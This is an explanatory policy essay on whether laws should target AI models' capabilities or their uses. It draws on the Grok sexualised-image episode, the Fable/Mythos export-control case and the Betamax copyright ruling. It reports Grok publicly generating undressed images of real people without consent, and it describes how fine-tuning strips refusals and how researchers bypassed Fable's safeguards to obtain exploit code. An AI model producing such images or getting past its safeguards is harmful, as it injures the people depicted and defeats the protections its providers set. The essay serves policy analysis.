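# Regulating general-purpose AI models by what they can produce rather than how they are used

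## Rules on outputs, uses and tools

A capability-based prohibition forbids making or supplying a tool because of what the tool can produce, whether or not anyone has misused it. A use-based rule applies instead to the person who uses a tool harmfully. The US Supreme Court faced a version of this choice in 1984, when it decided film studios' suit against the maker of the Betamax videocassette recorder. The choice arose for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, in 2026, when Britain, the European Union and the US state of Minnesota adopted laws against generators of sexual images. Much of the debate over those laws stems from what happened on one social network over a few days.

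### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has its own app and website, and a public account on the social network X that replies to anyone who mentions it in a post. According to a Virginia lawsuit described in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the company let all users generate and edit images starting in December 2025. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph with a short request for Grok to put the person in a bikini or take her clothes off, and the account would post the altered picture publicly.

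For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and 97.5 per cent of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the posts requested images, but the 97.5 per cent figure also includes ordinary questions, so it is evidence of how people summoned Grok, not of how many pictures they altered against someone's will.

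The number of images Grok posted jumped on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the following nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate produced the best-known estimate, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The Center, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in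 the sample were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children. The Center scaled up these counts to estimate the totals.

Those last digits are an artefact of the multiplication. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone could put it off by about a fifth in either direction, and mistakes in judging age could add to that. The Center also counted a picture as sexualised if the person wore underwear or swimwear, and it did not say how many of the people shown had consented, as AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted. Whether a given picture among the 3 million is prohibited material, meaning output that a particular law forbids, depends on that law's definitions. The New York Times looked only for sexualised images of women. It used two AI models to analyse 525,000 of the posts, checked a selection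 by hand and produced a deliberately cautious estimate of 1.8 million.

Both numbers are enormous, but the larger one has been repeated without its qualifications. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and a researcher's category as a legal one. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, presented the estimate to Minnesota's legislators in March 2026, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

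Malaysia and Indonesia quickly announced temporary bans. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By October Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its legal duties, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a second inquiry on 26 January, into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before building it into the platform. It was still open in early December. Virginia and Oregon sued in November under their consumer protection statutes.

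The company has blamed its users throughout. In January an X spokesperson told reporters, as quoted by TechSpot, that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July xAI sued a user whom it accused of generating sexual images of children. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company was at the same time defending a claim in London on whether a developer must answer for what its users make. By November xAI had brought at least three such suits against users, and it said in a statement, reproduced in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), that the culprits had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". Virginia's attorney general had already alleged in a complaint that for these defendants "weak safeguards were not a failure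 but a feature".

### What a model is, and what a system adds

That dispute turns on what the company supplied, and the answer has several layers.

The lowest layer of a generative AI system is the model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. The weights are set by training. A text model in training predicts the hidden next word of a passage, and the training program then adjusts every weight so that the prediction would have been slightly better. After an immense number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text. It writes a reply by predicting one word or fragment, adding it to the text, and predicting again.

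Many image models learn differently. The training program adds random speckle to a captioned picture, and the model learns to estimate the speckle so that the program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts with only speckle and removes a little at a time, using the user's words to guide each step. To edit a photograph, the model also receives the photograph and gradually produces a picture that keeps most of it.

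An image model combines what it has learned, so it can draw a face in a setting where no training picture showed that face. This makes it useful, but it also means that its developers do not know the full range of its outputs when they finish it and have to find out by testing. The weights contain no list of the pictures the model can make, and an inspector cannot point to a capability as they could to the blade of a knife.

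Developers therefore add safeguards, which are meant to stop a model from producing prohibited material. Some safeguards shape the model's weights, as when the developer removes sexual pictures from the training data or trains the finished model to refuse certain requests. Others work outside the model. A filter can reject a prompt before it reaches the model or check a picture before it reaches the user. The company can also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every request, to tell the model what to decline. Virginia's complaint cites Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent".

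An AI system consists of a model and its interface, filters and settings, and one model can be part of several systems. Grok, for example, began as a general-purpose assistant, and X then embedded a version of the model in its platform, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* explains; Vergnolle counts three variants of the service. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users (The Independent gives the 9th), and about a week later it announced that the X account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website, where people kept generating sexual content in private. A provider can create such differences in a day by changing filters or instructions, without changing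 the model's weights.

So the claim that "Grok can undress people" could be true of one version of Grok and false of another at the same time. Some commentary overlooks this. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that taking down images and punishing users leaves the cause in place, and that regulators should govern capabilities "at the model level". The first point is persuasive. But the fault it describes, a missing safeguard against unlawful images, is mostly in the system, and a regulator could order the company to add that safeguard without setting any requirements for the underlying model.

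The difference between safeguards trained into a model and filters added around it matters most once the model leaves its developer's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and change them. The download includes whatever the developer trained into the weights, but not a filter that runs on the developer's website, and a user who receives a filter as separate software can leave it switched off. The user can also fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does. Fine-tuning can teach a model a hospital's way of writing reports or an illustrator's style, but it can also weaken the refusals the developer trained into it.

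Fine-tuning often leaves the original weights alone and stores the change in an adapter, a file of extra weights that the user loads on top of the model. An adapter may be a hundredth of the model's size or less. People trade adapters online, but an adapter produces nothing until somebody combines it with a model.

### Output, use and tool

A rule against sexual images made without consent can apply to publishing the image, making it, or supplying the means of making it.

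The UK regulates outputs when it makes it illegal to share intimate images of a person without consent. The duties that Ofcom is enforcing against X follow from that law. A platform must assess the risk that people will see such material, take steps to prevent it and take it down quickly. A rule of this kind applies however the picture was made, so it does not depend on any theory of AI. Its weakness is that it applies only once the picture exists. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 of them, including 46 women, were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. (Eight had manipulated pictures live at the time, and 22 had a page in their name that linked to a tool for making them; the two groups may overlap.) The rules in force left victims to find and report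 the images, and set platforms no deadline for removing them. The US and the UK now require removal within 48 hours, though strangers can copy a picture many times before then.

A rule on use applies to the person who uses a model to make an image. One witness told Minnesota's legislators in February 2026 that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had taken a family photograph from her private Facebook account and made pornographic images and videos from it, and had done the same to more than 80 other women. He would break a use-based rule by making the first picture, even if he never showed it to anyone. xAI also favours this approach, saying that the authorities should prosecute the people who type the requests. But those people can be hard to find. RAINN testified in Minnesota that more than half of victims do not know who did it.

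The third point is the tool, where a law addresses the provider, the person or company that makes a model or system available to others. One example is the EU's ban on "nudifier" systems, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. Heinz and Batista Cabanas, in *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, quote Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who said that since the law could not enforce human behaviour, "we are going against the technology itself". A rule on tools can act before there is a victim, and the providers it addresses are few and usually easy to find. But it has to describe a technology by what it might produce, and it may take that technology away from people who would never have misused it.

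These rules can overlap. If a picture is posted through Grok, the person who asked for it could break a rule on use, X could break a rule on outputs, and xAI could break a rule on tools.

### Four systems

With a machine that does one thing, a rule on tools is fairly easy to write. Four systems show how quickly that changes.

System A is an app sold to undress people in photographs. Such apps take an ordinary picture, infer the shape of the body from pose, lighting and skin tone, and generate a nude body to match. Nudification means making a realistic image that shows a real, identifiable person's intimate parts when the original did not. Sellers offer the apps on phones, on websites and through bots on messaging services. Some label them as art or entertainment, while others advertise their purpose openly. Minnesota legislators saw the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want" and read that sixteen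 such websites drew 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. The underlying model may be general-purpose, in which case the interface and advertising make the product an undressing app.

System B is a general image model that a company runs on its own computers, with safeguards, for customers who want product photographs, storyboards and birthday cards. Virginia maintains that most major AI developers have designed their products so that people cannot use them to produce sexualised images. Virginia is litigating against one of those developers' competitors, and "cannot" is probably too strong, since determined users keep looking for wordings that get past the filters. But a company that hosts its model sees the requests, can close a gap when it learns of one and can suspend an account. Grok is hosted in the same way, so the states complain about missing safeguards rather than the existence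 of an image generator.

System C is a general image model with open weights. At release, it may behave as well as system B, but afterward its developer does not see users' requests and cannot recall copies of the model. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, but they do not settle whether the developer, the person who modified the weights or the website that hosts them should be responsible.

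System D is an adapter trained on pictures of one real person, all of which may be innocent, such as holiday snaps or press photographs. The adapter encodes only that person's likeness, and its owner may want it for portraits of herself. Somebody else can load it into an open-weight model that generates nudes of imaginary people, and the combination will generate nudes of her, although neither file could alone.

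A law that has to deal with all four needs to define "capable of". If a tool is capable of producing prohibited material whenever anyone, with any amount of effort, can get it to do so once, then systems A, B and C are all unlawful, and perhaps ordinary photo-editing software is too. If the phrase means that a normal user gets the material on request, system B is lawful for as long as its safeguards hold, and system C may become unlawful after a stranger fine-tunes it. If it refers to what the seller designed the tool to do, the law catches little besides system A. The result of a test will also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out what a model can do. An afternoon of plain requests and a month of expert work can give opposite answers about the same weights. The drafter has to decide how hard the tester may try, whether the tester may alter the weights or add an adapter,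 and whether to test the model or the system that people use.

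## Deciding whether to regulate the model or its use

A drafter first has to decide whether the law should regulate the model itself or only pursue the people who misuse it. The question of how hard a tester may try to make the model produce harmful outputs comes after that. Much depends on the kind of output, since some outputs are harmful whoever asks for them and others only if someone misuses them. People on both sides tend to generalise from whichever kind they have in mind.

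### The case for addressing the provider

Supporters of rules on tools usually argue first that users are hard to catch. Someone can make a sexual image of a colleague from an anonymous account and never show it to her. RAINN says most victims cannot identify the person responsible, and a use-based rule gives those victims nobody to sue. A prosecutor who finds one user also does little to stop the next, while a provider that changes its filters changes what every user of its system can do. Many economists who study law would place liability on the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, which they call the least-cost avoider.

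Timing also matters, because compensation works reasonably well for a dented car, badly for a picture that strangers have copied, and hardly at all for a released pathogen. A Just Security article adds that taking images down requires more work as their number grows. It compares image generators to explosives, whose lawful uses don't justify putting them in consumer goods. The comparison is loose, since explosives can hurt people by accident, whereas somebody has to ask an image model for a harmful picture. The article argues more carefully that dual use is a poor defence when the harmful use is foreseeable, the harm is severe and proportionate controls could reduce it. The last condition is the hardest to apply. Grok plainly met it, because X was able to add controls within weeks, but a provider that had already added every reasonable control would not.

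Advocates for victims and children have pressed for rules of this kind. Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, called in 2025 for a total ban on nudification apps. In the United States, MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes the statute as a shift from penalising people who create or share images to restricting the tools they use.

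The standard reply is that banned tools move abroad. Some are already there. The company Meta sued in 2025 over advertisements for CrushAI, an undressing app, was a Hong Kong company. Just Security's own criticism of X supports the reply. When X blocked certain requests only in some countries, the article objected that users could get round the block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and that a picture made in a permissive country can reach a victim elsewhere within minutes. Both points apply equally to a ban that one country adopts alone. Such a ban would still let the authorities put pressure on app stores, payment companies and advertisers at home. That probably matters most for casual users, such as a pupil with a classmate's photograph, and the ban would do much less to stop determined users.

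### What a model cannot see

The best-known case against focusing regulation on the model is *AI safety is not a model property*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts outside the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email may say only that a project deadline is near and that the recipient should click to see the details. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. To make the model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to make it refuse all emails of that kind, including those that marketing departments send. They make the same point about biology, where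 most questions that a would-be terrorist needs to ask are ordinary laboratory questions. Disinformation is even harder to prevent this way, because a model that never stated a falsehood could still help a propagandist. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy which found that true but misleading posts on social media had fifty times the effect of false ones.

In "AI safety is not a model property", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that trying to make a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They think testers who check whether a model can be misused will always find that it can. If they are right, a statute based only on whether a model can be misused does not distinguish one general-purpose model from another.

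Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse requests for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included intimate images made without consent as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person shown consented. To refuse every non-consensual nude, a model would have to refuse all nudes. But they added that many developers sensibly accept this, because users lose far less when a model refuses to draw nudes than when it refuses to write emails.

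That footnote is more useful to a drafter than the essay's title because it shifts the question from principle to how much lawful output a provider must block to stop the unlawful part. Stopping phishing would mean blocking an enormous amount of lawful output, while stopping nudification would mean blocking fairly little, perhaps less than the footnote implies. If a user submits a photograph and asks a system to undress the person in it, that person probably exists, so the system can refuse such requests and still draw imaginary figures for a painter. The rule would still block some lawful uses, such as adults requesting such pictures of themselves. A drafter can reasonably accept that loss but should acknowledge it.

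Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied to the essay in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already named exceptions, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest, though they still differ on how many exceptions there are.

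Narayanan and Kapoor would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They think misuse is much easier to detect afterwards than to prevent request by request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, and sometimes at the attack that followed. Their argument is thus about the information available to the model, and the company running it has much more.

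The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is closer to a purely use-based position on intimate images. It notes that 48 states already have laws against distributing them, alongside older laws on harassment, extortion and defamation, and it wants Congress to build on those. EFF objects to takedown procedures and to new property rights in a person's likeness, which it fears would suppress satire. These objections do not directly apply to a ban on undressing tools. EFF's alternative also leaves a gap, because a law against distribution does not cover someone who makes the images and keeps them.

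While the EU was still negotiating its ban, AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, proposed a compromise. In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but wanted it to cover only systems that make such images easier to produce and lack adequate safeguards. A system whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass would stay lawful. If a third party strips the safeguards from a model and builds an application on it, that party would be liable, not the original developer. They also wanted any tool that edits pictures of real people to require those people's consent, with exceptions for art and satire. This would supply some of the missing context, although a user ticking a box on somebody else's behalf does not prove that the person consented. The scope of the ban would depend mostly on what counts as "adequate", which regulators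 would have to define through testing.

### Marginal risk

Banning a model that can cause harm may achieve little if people could cause the same harm without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring an open-weight model's marginal risk, which is the extent to which it increases the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow.

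Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists in order. For nudification, the analyst might first specify the threat, such as a teenager with a phone and a classmate's holiday photograph. The second step is to consider the risk that already exists: the teenager could use photo-editing software, but it takes skill and time. The third is to list existing defences, such as criminal law and takedown. The fourth is to gather evidence of what the model adds, which here would be fast, realistic results without any need for skill. The fifth is to judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and the sixth is to set out the assumptions and uncertainties.

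Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that earlier studies had mostly failed to assess marginal risk clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the framework, report that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for intimate images made without consent. The method therefore favours neither side of the debate, and it supports intervention on intimate images, the case most relevant to the laws of 2026. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the same idea to the most capable open-weight models. It found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting their weights, but recommended that the government keep the option to do so.

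Findings like these go out of date. The result on software vulnerabilities concerned the open models of early 2024. In June 2026, Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos is a closed model, so it does not refute the earlier result, but it shows why a legislature should not write one year's findings into a statute.

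If a regulator compares each new model with whatever is already available, every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A series of models could then each pass the test by adding only a little capability, even if the total increase was large. A drafter can avoid this by limiting the baseline to sources other than AI.

### Duties that a capability triggers

A law can require a developer whose model passes a capability threshold to test it, report on it or guard it more carefully, while still allowing the developer to supply it. Rules on weapons and cyber risk have mostly taken this form.

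President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

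Two features made this definition very broad. First, it included any model that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) explained the reason: training a model could cost tens of millions of dollars, but a few hundred dollars of further training could stop it from refusing dangerous tasks. Second, as the text NTIA reproduces shows, a model met the definition even if users received it with technical safeguards meant to block the dangerous tasks.

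Those two features would have been ruinous in a ban, because it would have outlawed well-guarded commercial models along with unguarded ones. They were sensible in the order, which required companies developing such models to give the government certain information on an ongoing basis, according to the law firm Covington (2023). Officials who want to know where dangerous capabilities exist need to hear about guarded models too. Covering a developer unnecessarily also did little harm, since the developer had to file reports but could keep selling. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

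California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, went further. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, a measure of size that serves as a rough proxy for capability. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill therefore combined duties with a conditional ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and made an argument for regulating use, objecting partly that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting.

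SB 53, which California enacted a year later, dropped the conditional ban. It has been in force since January 2026, keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must also publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is a marginal-risk test, and because it doesn't count foundation models as sources, its baseline does not rise each time a company releases a new one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from January 2027.

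The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in relative terms, as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The definition does not mention weapons, so a model can qualify through general ability alone. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model, so a breach of duty may end in something close to a ban. These duties apply to models, whereas the Act's new prohibition on generators of sexual images applies to AI systems.

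US federal policy moved towards voluntary arrangements. An order of 2 June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order extended government oversight without requiring a licence or prior clearance. But ten days after the order, the government used its powers over exports to impose licensing on two models.

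### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but had different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with filters that blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

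Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Soon afterwards the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

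The order makes more sense as a rule about the model than as a rule about systems. If Fable's safeguards can fail, selling Fable abroad comes close to selling Mythos abroad. As a rule about systems, the order is odd, because the reported fault was in Fable's safeguards and gave the government no new information about Mythos. It is uncertain whether officials reasoned this way. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

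Anthropic defended itself with an argument from marginal risk. In its own tests, it found that less capable models, including its Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. This was the right comparison for deciding whether the bypass had exposed abilities peculiar to Mythos, although rival models are a poor baseline for judging AI as a whole, for the reason given above.

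The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look actively for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. The company had other reasons to settle. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and that investors would worry about a government able to switch its models off at will. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also stops ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine programming.

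Anthropic still sells its strongest model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, and they cost the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, their test scores differ because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks. On a set of scientific tasks, Fable scores 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3. For rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, the company gives only a Mythos score, 89.6 per cent.

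A definition that disregards safeguards, like the one in the 2023 order, counts both Fable and Mythos as dangerous. That suits a duty to report or to protect the weights, because a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos's weights, without the filters. But a ban based on that definition would take Fable away from the public because of what Mythos can do. A ban that takes the whole system into account, including its safeguards, could permit Fable and restrict Mythos to vetted users. Vetting also partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. The model still cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker, but Anthropic can ask who is applying and why, as long as it keeps control of the weights.

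A system-level ban must also specify how badly safeguards must fail before the product becomes unlawful, which the June order did not do. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were generally enough to recall a model, nearly all new releases by the leading companies would stop, though it supports a statutory power to block unsafe ones. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale for judging bypasses. The proposed criteria are how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it opens up, how much effort an attacker needs to exploit it, and how easily others could find it. Because these companies have a commercial interest in where the threshold falls, a legislature might borrow the criteria and set the threshold itself.

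## The videocassette recorder case and the test of lawful use

American courts had to decide how much misuse makes a general tool unlawful long before anyone wrote a statute about AI. In 1976, Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony over the Betamax, its home videocassette recorder. They sought damages, Sony's profits and an injunction against making and marketing the machine. They sought nothing from the people who used it, and the one owner they named as a defendant, William Griffiths, was a client of their own law firm.

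The studios claimed secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits. They argued that owners of videocassette recorders infringed copyright when they taped films off the air, and that Sony was responsible because it had sold them the recorders. A trial court rejected the claim in 1979, and an appeals court accepted it in 1981. The U.S. Supreme Court heard arguments twice before ruling for Sony by five votes to four in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984).

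### What owners did with the machine

The Betamax had its own tuner, so it could record one channel while its owner watched another, and a timer, so it could record while the owner was out. Each side surveyed several hundred owners in 1978. Both surveys found that most people used the machine mainly for "time-shifting", which meant recording a programme, watching it once later and erasing it. Many also kept tapes. Owners had an average of between 25 and 32 tapes, and at least 40 per cent of those in the studios' survey had a library of more than ten.

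Sony presented evidence that many copyright owners did not object to home taping. Officials from the baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues testified that they had no objection, and sport made up 7.3 per cent of Betamax use. An educational station in Los Angeles published a guide to 107 programmes, of which 62 allowed some home taping and 21 allowed it without restriction. Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day, called taping a real service to them. Universal and Disney together accounted for well below 10 per cent of television programming.

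This evidence does not establish what share of taping was lawful. The guide covered one public station. Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in his dissent that nobody had shown whether the sports leagues owned the copyright in broadcasts of their games, and that entertainment shows made up more than 80 per cent of what people recorded. The trial judge had declined to estimate the lawful share, and the majority adopted a test that did not require an estimate.

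### A rule borrowed from patent law

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, began with precedents in which courts had imposed liability for another person's infringement, although the Copyright Act did not expressly provide for it. The studios relied mainly on a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*, whose producer had sold it to dealers and advertised public showings. Stevens replied that the producer had supplied the copyrighted story itself, whereas Sony supplied only a machine and the studios supplied the programmes. In other cases the defendant had some continuing control over the infringer, as a dance hall does over the band it hires, but Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale.

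The remaining claim was that Sony had sold a machine knowing, in a general way, that some buyers would use it to infringe copyright. Stevens found no copyright case that imposed liability on that basis, so he turned to patent law.

Patent law prohibits selling certain parts and materials for use in someone else's infringement. Under section 271(c) of title 35 of the U.S. Code (2011), the seller must know that the item is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringing. The section exempts any "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use", meaning ordinary goods with real lawful uses. The exemption stops patent owners from extending their monopolies to things they did not invent. One of Blackmun's examples was dry ice used in a patented refrigeration system. Without the exemption, the patent owner could also control sales of dry ice.

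Stevens saw the same danger in the studios' claim. The studios held copyright in films, but winning would have let them control the sale of recorders too. It would also have hurt other copyright owners who wanted viewers to tape their programmes. He concluded that a copyright owner suing the seller of copying equipment could win only if the remedy affected only that owner's works, or if the owner spoke for virtually all the copyright owners with an interest in the result. The two studios owned less than a tenth of the programming, so they did not speak for virtually all the owners.

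The majority then said that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the product for legitimate purposes. In the next sentence, it added that the product "need merely be capable of substantial noninfringing uses."

Time-shifting met that standard because many copyright owners allowed it and, where they did not, the majority held that it was fair use, an exception in copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. Viewers made the tapes for private use, and they could already watch the programmes free of charge. The studios admitted that they had suffered no harm so far, and the trial judge found that they had not shown future harm was likely.

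### What "capable of" does in the test

The rule's first sentence concerns whether buyers widely use a product lawfully, which takes surveys to establish, while the second concerns only whether they could use it lawfully. Under the second, a court that finds one substantial lawful use can stop there, however many other buyers infringe. "Capable of" is also looser than the statute's "suitable for", since a machine may be capable of a job that it does badly.

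*Sony* protects the seller of a product that is capable of lawful use, whereas a capability-based prohibition makes the seller liable if the product is capable of a prohibited use. A general-purpose tool usually has both kinds of use, and either rule can decide the case on one kind alone. The Betamax could record Fred Rogers's programme with his permission, and it could also record a Universal film for someone's permanent library. The first use was enough to keep the machine on sale under *Sony*, but a statute against machines capable of infringing copying would have banned it because of the second.

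*Sony* does not stop a legislature from writing the harsher rule, because the decision interpreted the Copyright Act and did not give anyone a constitutional right to sell a recorder. Stevens observed that Congress had not enacted "a flat prohibition against the sale of machines that make such copying possible", and added that it might well take a fresh look at the technology.

### Questions the majority did not answer

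The majority never said how much lawful use is "substantial". It also referred to "commercially significant" uses but declined to define that phrase precisely, because time-shifting would qualify under any definition. That was enough to decide the case, but it gave little guidance to the maker of a product with a small lawful market.

The decision also leaves unclear how far future lawful uses count. The word "capable" suggests that they do, and Stevens relied partly on the potential for more copyright owners to authorise taping. But people were already time-shifting on a large scale, so the Court did not have to decide whether a company whose customers nearly all infringe today may rely on lawful uses that might develop later.

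The possibility of redesigning the recorder got even less attention. As an alternative to a ban on sales, the studios had asked for an order requiring Sony to make the Betamax unable to record copyrighted works off the air. The trial judge refused any injunction because it would also deprive people of lawful recording. Blackmun suggested that Sony might be able to build a recorder that let broadcasters jam the taping of individual programmes. The majority did not say whether it would still protect a seller who could prevent infringement cheaply but chose not to.

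In 1984 a duty to redesign would mostly have affected machines that Sony had not yet sold. Picker observes in *Rewinding Sony* that combining software with communication produces goods that can "evolve in real-time". A company that can update its product every week has many chances to prevent misuse after the sale, so Stevens's point about the single moment of contact does not apply to it. The same is true of providers that host generative models on their own computers.

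### Blackmun's test

Blackmun, joined by three other justices, would have based liability on how buyers use a product. He wrote that its makers and sellers are not liable for infringing uses if a significant portion of its use is lawful, but may be liable if virtually all of its use is infringing. His reason was that someone who sells a product that nobody would buy for lawful purposes alone is knowingly profiting from infringement.

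Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought the majority's wording made the doctrine meaningless, because only "the most unimaginative manufacturer" would fail to show that a copying device was capable of some substantial lawful use. He assumed Congress had wanted to stop the sale of products that people used almost exclusively to infringe, even if lawful uses existed.

Suppose the owners of a device make 1,000 recordings, of which 50 are lawful. Under the majority's test, the seller is not liable if those 50 represent a substantial use, or perhaps if the device could support many more like them. Under Blackmun's test, a court must decide whether 5 per cent is a "significant portion" or whether 95 per cent is "virtually all". Both tests leave a quantity undefined, but Blackmun's also requires someone to measure how much of the recording is lawful. That is difficult before a product goes on sale,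 and the answer may change as its customers change, so a company that designed a recorder in good faith could become liable because of who bought it.

Blackmun would have sent the case back for a finding on how much recording was infringing, rather than ruling for the studios outright. The appeals court had relied on the fact that virtually all television programming is copyrighted, but he thought the relevant figure was the share of use that infringed. He also acknowledged that if time-shifting was fair use, Sony would win under almost any test, since both sides agreed that time-shifting was the machine's main use. Sony would therefore have won under the narrower "widely used" sentence, even without the majority's famous phrase.

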